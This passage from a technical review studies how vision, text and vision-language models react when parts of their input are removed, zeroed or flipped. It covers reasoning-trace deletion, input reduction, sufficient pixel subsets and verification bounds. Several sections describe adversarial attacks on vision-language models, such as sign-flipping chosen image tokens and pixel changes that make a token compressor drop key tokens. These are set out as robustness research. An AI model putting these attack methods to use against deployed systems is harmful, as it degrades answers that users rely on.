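| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.70 | 81.70 | 60.80 | 83.20 | 81.42 | 77.55 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.60 | 85.70 | 76.50 | 86.99 | 86.53 | 84.75 |

Five of the six models lost little on MMBench when 10% of the tokens were set to zero, and four of them lost less than seven points when half were. Performance fell more on reading text, probably because letters are less redundant than the parts of an object.

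Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the exception, losing 55 points on MMBench when 10% of its tokens were zeroed. Missing information can't be the main reason, since the smaller and larger models in the same family each lost less than three points. The zeros themselves seem to disrupt this model, much as black squares disrupt ResNet-50. Adding random noise to 10% of the tokens instead left its accuracy at 62.46%. The 72B model showed the opposite pattern, scoring 88.31% after zeroing and 32.43% after noise. The effect of a fill value therefore depends on the model, even within one family.

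Zhang and colleagues tested chosen tokens only with a different attack, the sign flip, which multiplies every number in a token by −1. This overwrites the token with misleading content instead of removing it. To choose the tokens, they used a simplified attention calculation on the image tokens alone:

Attn(V) = softmax(VVᵀ / √d) V,

where V is the matrix of image tokens and d is the length of each token. They looked for the 10% of tokens whose alteration would change Attn(V) most. Because this favours tokens with large values, whose effect later layers may cancel, they subtracted a penalty for such tokens. The search never runs the language model and takes about 36 milliseconds.

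Across six models and four benchmarks, flipping the chosen tokens reduced accuracy more than flipping the same number at random in 16 of 24 comparisons, equally in four and less in four. In half of the comparisons, the extra loss was below one percentage point, sometimes because random flips had already reduced accuracy almost to zero. The largest difference was for InternVL3.5-38B on HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, where accuracy was 73.40% with random flips and 52.31% with chosen ones.

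In these experiments, how the attacker changed the tokens usually mattered more than which tokens it changed. On OCRBench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 82.90% after Zhang and colleagues zeroed a random 10% of its tokens and 2.00% after they flipped a random 10%. Flipping moves a token twice as far from its original value as zeroing does. These results do not measure the effect of adversarial removal. Measuring that would require running the same search but zeroing the chosen tokens or leaving them out.

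### Tokens that a compressor removes

Some systems routinely remove image tokens to save computation. A compressor keeps or merges the tokens that seem most informative, to limit the harm. In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four compressors on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which normally reads 576 tokens per image. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the real image and incorrectly with a black one, to ensure that the answers depended on the image.

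Average accuracy was 93.2% with all 576 image tokens, about 83% with 64 and about 58% with 16. Removing nearly nine tenths of the tokens thus lowered accuracy by about ten points when a compressor chose well which ones to keep. Yan and colleagues filled the empty positions with copies of similar tokens that the compressor had kept, so the model still received 576 tokens.

Whether a given number of tokens is enough can depend on which ones remain. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected slightly altered images that LLaVA interpreted correctly with all the image tokens but not after compression. They replaced 7.5% of the directly kept tokens with ones the compressor had dropped, then ran the model again.

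| Exchange | Answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|
| Random tokens in, random tokens out | 17.4 |
| Helpful tokens in, random tokens out | 33.4 |
| Random tokens in, unhelpful tokens out | 28.0 |
| Helpful tokens in, unhelpful tokens out | 42.0 |

The number of tokens was the same in every row, so the additional corrections came from the choice of tokens. Li, Zhang and colleagues used the correct answer to judge which tokens were helpful, so a compressor in actual use could not apply their method. They also took each image at the first point in an attack where compression caused an error. These images were probably close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, which may be why even random exchanges corrected one in six.

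An attacker can exploit this by altering the image so that the compressor drops the wrong tokens. The attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues lowers the priority of important tokens and tries to preserve their content. Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and compressor, it caused errors only after compression on 20.35% of the tested images, and errors with all tokens present on 6.92%. Yan and colleagues used a similar attack that changed pixels by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. It lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points when the model kept all 576 tokens and by 15.6 points when it kept 16. In both studies the attacker changes pixels, but much of the harm comes from the token removal that follows.

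### Deleting a language model's earlier reasoning

Large language models also read text that they have written themselves. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it acts or answers. In a conversation with several turns, its input may include the traces from earlier turns. Systems often delete these traces when they pass a conversation from one provider's model to another's. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of deleting them in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*.

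They deleted only the reasoning traces of earlier turns. They kept the user's requests, the model's earlier actions and answers, the results of those actions, and the trace of the current turn. The study therefore doesn't test the effect of removing words from a question or evidence from a document. In principle, the model could work out much of what the deleted traces contained again from the remaining text.

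The tasks came from a public benchmark in which a model uses software tools over two to eight turns. An automatic checker determined whether each session succeeded. Li, Jia and colleagues tested eight models under three conditions: keeping all traces, deleting every earlier trace, and deleting the traces from the first 40% of turns. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs of the experiment. The table shows success rates in per cent. A positive loss means that the model did worse when all earlier traces were deleted.

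| Model | All traces kept | First 40% deleted | All earlier traces deleted | Loss from deleting all (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 14.7 | 0.5 | +51.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 6.3 | 2.7 | +16.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 23.8 | 27.8 | +1.3 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 39.2 | 40.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 36.2 | 34.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 35.4 | 37.4 | −3.1 |
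| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.9 | −3.9 |

The same fixed rule thus sharply lowered one model's score and slightly raised another's. Size doesn't explain the difference, since of three models with 32 billion parameters, one lost 51.3 points, one lost 1.3 and one gained 0.2. The gain for R1-Distill-14B is less impressive than it looks, because the model failed at least 95% of its tasks in every condition. Deleting more traces did not always do more harm. GLM-Z1-32B lost 5.3 points when the first 40% of traces were deleted, but only 1.3 when all the earlier ones were.

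The success rate also does not capture changes in behaviour. Qwen3-8B solved one task both with and without its traces, but used 6 tool calls with them and 410 without them. On another task, R1-Distill-14B repeated one command 418 times after the partial deletion. Baichuan-M2-32B stopped after one call on a task it had previously solved in four.

Li, Jia and colleagues suggest that the traces help some models stay on task more than they store facts. The collapse could also come from the unfamiliar format. A model that has always had a trace before each action may respond badly to a history without any, even if the traces contained nothing it needed. Replacing the traces with a short placeholder, or with irrelevant text of the same length, would help separate these explanations.

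The study includes one comparison with random deletion. On 200 tasks, Qwen3-32B had a success rate of 56.5% with all traces. Deleting a continuous half of them gave 54.5% and deleting a random half gave 55.0%, which is practically the same. But the model also scored 55.0% with all earlier traces removed, so the choice of which half to delete was unlikely to matter much. Baichuan-M2-32B would be a better model for this comparison, because its success rate drops by 51 points when all earlier traces are removed.

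Small samples can mislead in such tests. In an earlier trial with 40 tasks and three seeds, GLM-Z1-32B seemed to lose ten points, from 53.3% to 43.3%. With 794 tasks, the loss was 1.3 points (95% interval −1.3 to 3.9).

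## Removals that should change the answer and do not

Classifiers can also be undersensitive, meaning that they react too little to a removal. If someone deletes the sentence that answers a question, or hides all of a photograph except some sky, a sound model should change its answer or at least become less confident. An undersensitive model keeps its answer, often with high confidence. Researchers find such cases by reversing the search for harmful masks and removing as much of the input as they can without changing the prediction.

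A classifier can be right to keep its answer when only a few words remain. In the invented review "The plot drags, yet the acting is superb", deleting every word except "superb" raises the classifier's score from 1 to 3, and the answer "favourable" is still reasonable. It would be unreasonable if the only word left were "The". The search therefore needs a second step to check whether people can still work out the answer from the remaining words.

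### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, searched in this way with input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest leave-one-out score and stops when any further deletion would change the answer. To save computation, they estimated the scores from gradients, much like the patch rankings described earlier. In their tests, this selected the same words as using the exact scores. They added a beam search over the five least important words to find even shorter inputs that kept the same answer.

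Feng and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking a stretch of text from a paragraph. In SNLI, it reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact.

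After removal, the inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", while the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question was about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying paragraph included the practice grounds of two teams. The search deleted "Broncos" first. Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

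To check that the remainders were meaningless, Feng and colleagues showed one group of people the originals of 200 correctly classified examples per task and another group the shortened versions. As a control, they deleted random words from the originals to make versions of the same length, then asked people which of the two short versions they preferred. The figures are percentages, except SQuAD accuracy, which is an F1 score that gives credit for partly correct answers.

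| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The models still got all these examples right, because the search only makes removals that leave the answer unchanged. People did much worse on most of them and found the reduced texts about as random as the control texts. Human accuracy barely fell on neutral pairs, perhaps because people tend to choose "neutral" when they cannot tell. The control tests only how the remainders look to people, not how the models would handle random remainders of the same length.

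The SQuAD model's confidence of 0.91 is too high for the question "did". Picking the right answer is not itself an error, because the model has to pick some stretch of the paragraph whatever the question. Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the training objective, which rewards confident answers on complete texts and never rewards low confidence. Training for too long does not seem to be the cause, since versions of the model saved earlier in training behaved similarly.

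Fine-tuning the models to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers when given a reduced text made the reduced SQuAD questions longer, at an average of 4.97 words. Human accuracy on these questions rose to 51.61%, and the models lost no accuracy on full questions. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts had no such effect.

The remainders also work on other models, so overconfidence may not be the whole explanation. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses to a network with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) found that such remainders hardly depended on the random seed, architecture, pretraining or training domain. They also transferred between domains better than other equally short questions. Penalizing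 overconfidence on them improved neither generalization nor adversarial robustness, so a model whose remainders make more sense to people is not necessarily better.

### Sufficient pixels

For images, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for sufficient input subsets. Let f_c(x_S) be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class c when it sees only the pixels in S and a fill value replaces the rest. The set S is a sufficient input subset if

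f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

for a chosen threshold τ, such as 0.99, and S is minimal.

Carter and colleagues found these subsets by backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining pixel on its own and record the network's confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least, and repeat until no pixels remain.
3. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches τ.

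A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels would take about four billion. For larger images, Carter and colleagues developed Batched Gradient SIS, which ranks all the remaining pixels by one gradient with respect to the mask and removes 100 at a time. This takes about 900 gradient calculations. The subset always reaches the threshold, but it may be larger than necessary.

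On CIFAR-10, the networks needed less than 5% of the pixels on average to reach 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of each image's pixels (about 51) and filled the rest with the mean colour. They also trained new networks on images reduced this way. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Full images | Chosen 5% | Random 5% | Trained and tested on chosen 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
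|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 9.98 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 10.08 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 10.02 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

The first two columns of figures nearly match because the search keeps whichever pixels best preserve the network's answer. More surprisingly, 51 pixels are enough to preserve it, and the networks were on average slightly more confident with them than with the full image. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these 51-pixel images got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for intact images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network assigns a class with high confidence based on pixels that mean nothing to people.

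On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9.14% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object, such as on the plate and table around a pizza, the bamboo near a panda, or the sky behind a traffic light. Many lay along the borders of the image, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

However, the positions of the pixels depend partly on the search. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method favoured the edges of the image more than the original search did, and a cluster of ResNet20's pixels along the bottom edge came from how the original search broke ties. Both searches find pixels that are sufficient on their own, but they don't show which pixels the network uses when it is given the whole image.

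### Real signals or an effect of masking

Carter and colleagues' main evidence that the chosen pixels carry real statistical patterns is that new networks can learn from them. Networks trained on these pixels classified new images with almost no loss of accuracy, even when a network of another architecture had chosen the pixels. They should not have been able to do this if the pixels merely exploited one network's quirks. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy after training on a chosen 10% of the pixels, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full images.

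But the pattern of kept pixels may reveal the original network's answer, which is also a risk in the retraining tests described earlier. The CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, suggest that this happened.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.76 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
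| VGG16 | 93.27 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

A newly trained ResNet20 scored 94.88% on the 51 pixels chosen by ResNet18, higher than the 92.52% ResNet20 scores on full images, probably because the choice of pixels encoded ResNet18's prediction. On the pixels chosen by ResNet20, all three newly trained networks scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original ResNet20, although ResNet18 and VGG16 score higher than that on full images.

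Random pixels can't leak an answer in this way. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy, so even 51 scattered pixels carry a good deal of real information. The original networks scored about 10% on such images, which is chance level for ten classes. Their failure therefore comes largely from unfamiliarity with masked images, the problem behind missingness bias. Since their answers reflect the remaining evidence so poorly when the pixels are random, their confidence on chosen pixels is also hard to trust.

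The chosen pixels also transferred badly between existing networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, scored 25.8%, VGG16 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns and that each network learns to rely on different ones. Alternatively, a search with half a million runs may find pixels that happen to push one network towards the class when most of the image is blank. The other networks still scored much higher than the 10% they get on random pixels, so both explanations may be partly right.

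One way to tell them apart would be to search for pixels that make the network confident in a wrong class. If 5% of the pixels are usually enough for that too, we learn little about the evidence for the right class from finding that 5% are enough for it.

Reduced texts may transfer better because the search has fewer options. A ten-word sentence can be cut to one word in only ten ways, while there are vastly more ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels. SNLI also has only three classes, so a different network would often agree by chance. Shared patterns in the data probably contribute too, since Feng and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models to classify SNLI hypotheses without the premises.

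### A rule that confidence must not rise

Input reduction can miss the worst deletions, so failing to find one does not prove that a model is sound. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, looked for proofs. They required that for every shortened version x′ of a text x,

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the model's prediction for the full text. In other words, no deletion may make the model more confident in its original answer.

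In one test on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis, words were deleted from the premise. Given the full premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy", the model was 86.4% confident that a boy dressed in blue holds a toy. Deleting some of the premise raised its confidence to 91.9%. For a fifth of the test set, at least 78% of the premise could be deleted without lowering the model's confidence.

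The proofs use interval bound propagation, which replaces each number inside the network with a range wide enough to cover every possible deletion. The model was a fairly simple network with attention. Deleting a word changes the attention weights, but each result is still a weighted average of the remaining word vectors, so it lies between their smallest and largest values. Passing these ranges through the later layers gives an upper limit on P(ŷ | x′). If that limit is no higher than P(ŷ | x), no deletion breaks the rule. The ranges loosen with each layer, so the method can fail to verify a text that does satisfy the rule.

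Welbl and colleagues compared several ways of training the model. The table's first column gives ordinary SNLI accuracy as a percentage. The other columns give the percentage of texts that the model classified correctly and for which the stated method either proved that the rule holds or found no violation. Exhaustive search was practical only for texts of up to 12 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved by bounds | No violation found by beam search | No violation in exhaustive search, short texts |
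|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 5.13 |
| With random deletions | 76.37 | 5.09 | 6.27 | 8.59 |
| With the worst deletions found by beam search | 76.09 | 5.48 | 23.76 | 31.90 |
| With Feng and colleagues' entropy method | 77.32 | 5.82 | 6.28 | 8.90 |
| With the bounds | 75.51 | 18.36 | 19.26 | 20.68 |

Training with the bounds raised the share of texts verified from 2.8% under standard training to 18.4%. Beam search found violations for nearly all the texts that standard training left unverified, so loose bounds explain little of its low figure. They matter much more for the model trained on the worst deletions. On short texts, exhaustive search showed that this model satisfied the rule more often than the one trained with the bounds (31.90% against 20.68%), but the bounds could prove it for only 5.13%. Training with the bounds therefore gives the most proofs, but it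 may not produce the model that satisfies the rule most often.

On MNLI, a dataset with longer premises, training with the bounds raised the verified share from 7.77% to 17.44% but lowered accuracy from 60.00% to 44.95%. Guessing among the three classes gives about 33%, so the model lost more than half of its margin over chance.

The rule also counts any rise in confidence as a violation, even one from 0.80 to 0.81 after a deletion that removed nothing important. In the invented review, deleting "drags" ought to raise confidence that the review is favourable. Welbl and colleagues accept that deleting a hedge such as "somewhat" may be an exception, but say that such words are very rare in their data. Neutral pairs seem a bigger problem, because the less information a premise contains, the less likely it is to settle whether the hypothesis is true. Deleting words should therefore often raise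 confidence in "neutral", so the unverified texts can't all count as failures.

### Deleting the evidence for an answer

Another approach is to delete the text that supports an answer. Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) did this in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, using two datasets, CoQA and HotpotQA, in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. In one CoQA story about a kitten in a barn, XLNet correctly answered "no" to "Did she live alone?" It gave the same answer after the researchers removed the sentence that supported it.

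Each CoQA story was cut off after the evidence, so that later sentences could not repeat it, and the evidence was then deleted. Because most questions require the model to copy its answer from the story, any answer lost in the deletion was put back as a bare fragment, as in "Alan works in an office. park." In a second version, a language model wrote a new sentence containing the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the original correct answer. After the deletion, a low percentage is better, because the evidence for that answer is gone.

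| Model | CoQA, evidence present | Deleted, fragment added | Deleted, sentence added | HotpotQA, evidence present | Deleted, fragment added | Deleted, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 | 59.6 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | – | 46.4 | 40.4 | – | 14.1 | 11.4 |
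| text-davinci-003 | – | 28.0 | 17.3 | – | 25.6 | 18.0 |

On HotpotQA, RoBERTa-large matched the original answer more often without the evidence than with it. This was probably because the answer stood out as a stray fragment, since the match rate fell to 18.4% when the answer was part of a full sentence. BERT-large and XLNet-large stayed above 50% in both versions, so the fragment can't explain their results. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that the models use superficial cues, such as a colour word when the question asks about colour. Such a cue works as long as the answer is somewhere in the text.

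The models could answer "unknown", but they had hardly learned when to do so. Only 1.26% of CoQA's training questions had that answer, and none of HotpotQA's did. Training on stories without their evidence, with "unknown" as the correct answer, reduced exact matches with the old answer on CoQA to between 5% and 6.4% in the fragment version, with little loss on intact stories. Some of this reduction came from learning to spot the fragment, since BERT-large still gave the old answer in 32.9% of cases when the answer was in a full sentence.

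Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, tested newer language models by deleting a key sentence from a text and, separately, another sentence of the same length as a control. In 63% to 78% of these pairs, neither deletion changed the model's answer. On a dataset that pairs each text with an unanswerable version, the models repeated 18.3% to 22.4% of their correct answers when they read the unanswerable version.

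Some unchanged answers are harmless, because the model may remember the answer from training (which side of the road Americans drive on, for example) or other sentences in the text may support it. But when a model gave the same answer with the full text, the text without the evidence, and an equally long control text that kept the evidence, that answer was correct only 15% to 29% of the time.

Lei and Liu also found that deleting the key sentence often affects the model's output even when the answer stays the same. Before a language model writes the first token of an answer, it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. They measured the change in these scores as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores before and after the deletion. Among pairs with unchanged answers, deleting the key sentence changed the scores more than deleting the control did in 82.7% of cases, compared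 with the 50% expected by chance. The difference remained even when they ignored the 1,000 most likely tokens. A model's answer can thus be undersensitive to missing evidence while its scores for unlikely tokens still respond to it. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and far larger ones may behave differently.

### Fragile and undersensitive at once

A classifier can be both fragile and undersensitive on the same input, because the two properties involve different removals. It is fragile if some small removal makes its margin negative, and undersensitive if some large removal takes away the evidence but leaves the margin positive. Both can come from reliance on a few parts of the input.

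Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found both problems in three systems that grade school essays. They deleted words in order of their contribution to the score, starting with the lowest. A BERT-based system kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human graders after losing a quarter of the words. In a system that compares essays with stored graded examples, deleting 40% of the words changed the score by less than 1%. Deleting a similar share in an earlier study had lowered the same system's scores by 20%, so the choice of words matters here too. Two expert raters who read a sample of the altered essays agreed that the scores should have fallen.

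The same systems' scores also changed too much when a few words were added. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one topic raised every score from one system, by half of the full range on average. This is an addition, not a removal, but it points to the same cause. Singla and colleagues found that 30% to 50% of the words determined the score and that shuffling the words made little difference. If a system mostly adds up the effects of certain words, regardless of context, removing the other words will have little effect on the score, and adding a few strong ones will have too much.

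Training a classifier to tolerate small changes doesn't necessarily make it respond when the evidence is removed. Carter and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small adversarial changes also gave confident answers on sparse pixels that meant nothing to people. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label keeps its answer under any removal, including those that should change it. A test of tolerance to missing parts therefore needs a second test that removes the evidence and checks that the answer or the confidence changes.

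## Why chosen removals do so much more than random ones

Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between random and adversarial removal, and part of the gap would remain even if a classifier used its input as well as possible.

### A margin that adds up part by part

Suppose that the margin of an input with n parts is a sum of contributions,

M = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

and that removing part i subtracts cᵢ and changes nothing else. A positive contribution supports the predicted class, and a negative one supports its rival. The linear review classifier from the start of the report works in this way.

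If k parts go at random, each part stays with probability 1 − k/n, so the mean of the remaining margin is

(1 − k/n) M.

The actual margin depends on which parts go. Let σ² be the variance of the contributions, the average squared difference between a contribution and the mean contribution M/n. The variance of the remaining margin is then

σ² k(n − k) / (n − 1).

An adversary instead removes the k largest contributions, which leaves M minus their sum.

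Random removal shrinks the mean margin towards zero, but the mean reaches zero only when every part is gone. The classifier's answer therefore changes only if the removed parts include an unusually large share of those that support it.

Two invented examples, each with 100 parts and a margin of 20, show how large the difference can be. In the voting example, 60 parts contribute +1 each and 40 contribute −1 each. The adversary removes supporting votes. Twenty removals produce a tie, and the 21st changes the answer. A random set of 21 parts changes it only if all 21 are supporting votes, which has a probability of

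(60/100) × (59/99) × … × (40/80),

or about four in a million. After random removal of 90 parts, the mean margin is 2 and its standard deviation is about 3. The answer is still right 64% of the time, the classes tie 21% of the time, and the answer is wrong 15% of the time.

In the single-part example, one part contributes +21 and the other 99 share −1 equally. The adversary needs to remove only the large part. Removing 20 parts at random removes it 20% of the time.

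| Parts removed | Voting: right after random removal | Voting: after the worst removal | Single part: right after random removal | Single part: after the worst removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | right | 99% | wrong |
| 21 | 99.9996% | wrong | 79% | wrong |
| 50 | 97% | wrong | 50% | wrong |
| 90 | 64% | wrong | 10% | wrong |

In the voting example, chosen removals do more than random ones because most of the evidence cancels out. The supporting votes add up to 60, but the margin is only 20, so removing a third of those votes erases the margin. In the single-part example, chosen removals do more because almost all the evidence is in one part. If each of the 100 parts contributed 0.2 instead, the adversary would have no advantage over random removal and would have to remove every part.

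In the voting example, accuracy under random removal stays almost level and then drops, much as it does for vision transformers, whereas with a single decisive part it falls in a straight line from the first removal. This second pattern can be hard to see in an average over many inputs. If one input in ten depended on a single part and the rest were like the voting example, removing 20% of the parts at random would lower accuracy by about two points, while an adversary who removed one part from each input would lower it by ten.

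Dividing the evidence into more parts widens the gap. For a removed share f = k/n, the mean margin divided by its standard deviation is approximately

(M / (σ√n)) × √((1 − f) / f).

With 10,000 parts, 5,100 voting for the predicted class and 4,900 against, the margin is 200. M/(σ√n) is still about 2, and the answer is still right about 74% of the time after random removal of 90% of the parts. But an adversary can now change the answer by removing only 201 parts, or 2% of the input instead of 21%.

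Better training can't always close this gap. Removing 20 supporting votes in the voting example leaves 40 votes on each side, and no rule that sees only those votes can tell which class was ahead. In the single-part example, whether training can help depends on what the other 99 parts contain. If they hold evidence that the classifier ignores, training might teach the classifier to use that evidence.

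### What the additive model leaves out

The model assumes that the margin is zero when everything is hidden. A real classifier may favour some class even then, so a more general form is M = b + Σ cᵢ, where b is the margin with every part replaced by the fill. After random removal, the mean margin becomes

b + (1 − k/n)(M − b).

If M is 20 and b is −20, the mean reaches zero when half the parts are gone, so random removal alone is enough to defeat the classifier. This fits how ResNet50 collapses when half its patches are black but does much better with layer masking, since changing the fill changes b. A large positive b would instead make the classifier undersensitive, so that it keeps its answer even when the whole input is hidden.

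The contributions of different parts of the input can also depend on each other. In the photograph of two cats, hiding both would do much more harm than the sum of the effects of hiding each one alone. When there are several rival classes, the classifier has a separate margin over each, and the adversary can attack whichever margin is easiest to reverse.

### How much a single token can matter

The sensitivity of an input is the number of parts that would each change the answer if removed alone. If an input with n parts has sensitivity s, removing one part at random changes the answer with probability s/n, but an adversary can change it by removing one chosen part whenever s is at least 1. The sensitivity is zero in the voting example and one in both the single-part example and the eight-word review.

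For a transformer, the attention weights limit how much one token can matter within a layer. An attention layer computes a weighted average o = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ is the weight of token i and vᵢ is the vector that it supplies. If attention masking removes token j, the remaining weights grow in proportion until they add up to one again. The average then changes by

α_j / (1 − α_j) × (o − v_j).

With 196 tokens and equal weights, removing one token changes the average by 1/195 of the difference between the average and that token's vector. If the removed token has a weight of 0.9, the change is nine times the difference. Evenly spread attention therefore behaves like the voting example, and concentrated attention behaves like the single-part example.

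Longer inputs can reduce this effect. If all the scores that determine the weights lie between −B and B, no token in an input of n tokens can have a weight above e^(2B)/n. For B = 2 and 500 tokens, the limit is about 11%. But the scores in trained networks can span a wide range, and later layers can magnify a small change.

The calculation covers one layer and holds everything else fixed, so attention weights alone are a weak guide to which tokens matter. In the Patch-Fool experiments, overwriting the most-attended patch did only slightly more harm than overwriting a random one. The electrocardiogram models fit the calculation better, since MELP, which depended on fewer tokens, lost much more than NESA.

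### Random noise and the smallest adversarial change

The best-developed theory of the gap is about noise. Fawzi and colleagues compared the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer with the amount of random noise needed to change it. They measured size by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance r from the input. An adversary who moves straight towards it needs a perturbation of size r. In d dimensions, a step of length one in a random direction typically brings the input only about 1/√d closer to the boundary, so random noise has to be about √d times as large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so the factor is roughly 388.

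An attacker may also be able to choose freely within a random m-dimensional subspace, meaning any combination of m random directions. The required size is then about

√(d/m) × r.

If m is only 1% of d, this is ten times the smallest adversarial perturbation, instead of 388 times. So noise that is almost entirely random can still be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues added a condition. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that fits on each side and touches the boundary there. Let R be the smallest radius found in this way anywhere on the boundary. They define the curvature κ as 1/R and require

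κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d)

for every rival class whose boundary is close enough to matter, where r is the distance to that boundary. The factor ζ is at least 1 and depends on m and on how small a chance of failure is acceptable. R must therefore be at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary. For m = d/100, this means at least 500 times. For a single random direction and a 224 by 224 colour image, it means more than 750,000 times.

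Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) rule on four convolutional networks, using 1,000 images for each, and it predicted the measurements well. With m = d/100, the perturbations needed were on average 4% to 10% larger than the rule predicts. They plotted two-dimensional slices instead of measuring R, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where boundaries with different classes met.

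Unlike this noise, which changes almost every pixel slightly, removal changes a few pixels a lot, possibly far beyond the region where the boundary is flat. The image and the fill also determine the size and direction of the change, so the attacker can't reverse it or scale it down. For example, blacking out a white patch changes the brightness much more than blacking out a dark one. Setting m to the number of removed pixels would also be a mistake, because the theorem assumes the attacker can adjust the perturbation continuously within a randomly chosen subspace.

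Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, came a little closer to removal by including sparse noise, such as scattered black and white pixels. They measured its size by adding up the absolute changes to all the pixels. For a linear classifier with weights w, the size of random noise that changes the answer with a given small probability, divided by the size of the smallest adversarial change, is of the order of

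d × (largest absolute weight) / (Euclidean norm of w).

The ratio is √d if all the weights are equally large and d if only one is non-zero, so concentrated evidence widens the gap for sparse noise, as it does in the single-part example. For weights in a random direction, the ratio is about √(2d ln d), or roughly 1,900 for the same colour image. The result extends to networks whose boundary is nearly flat close to the input. But the adversary in this setting can put the whole change into one pixel, without the limits that real pixel values impose.

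### Counting the changed parts

Other theorems limit the number of parts an attacker may change but not the size of each change. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, studied a case much like the voting example. The "ℓ₀" in the title refers to the count of changed values. The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier sees d values,

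xᵢ = yμ + zᵢ, with μ = c/√d,

where c is a constant and the zᵢ are independent random noise. Each value says very little about the label, but all of them together identify it with a fixed error rate, however large d becomes.

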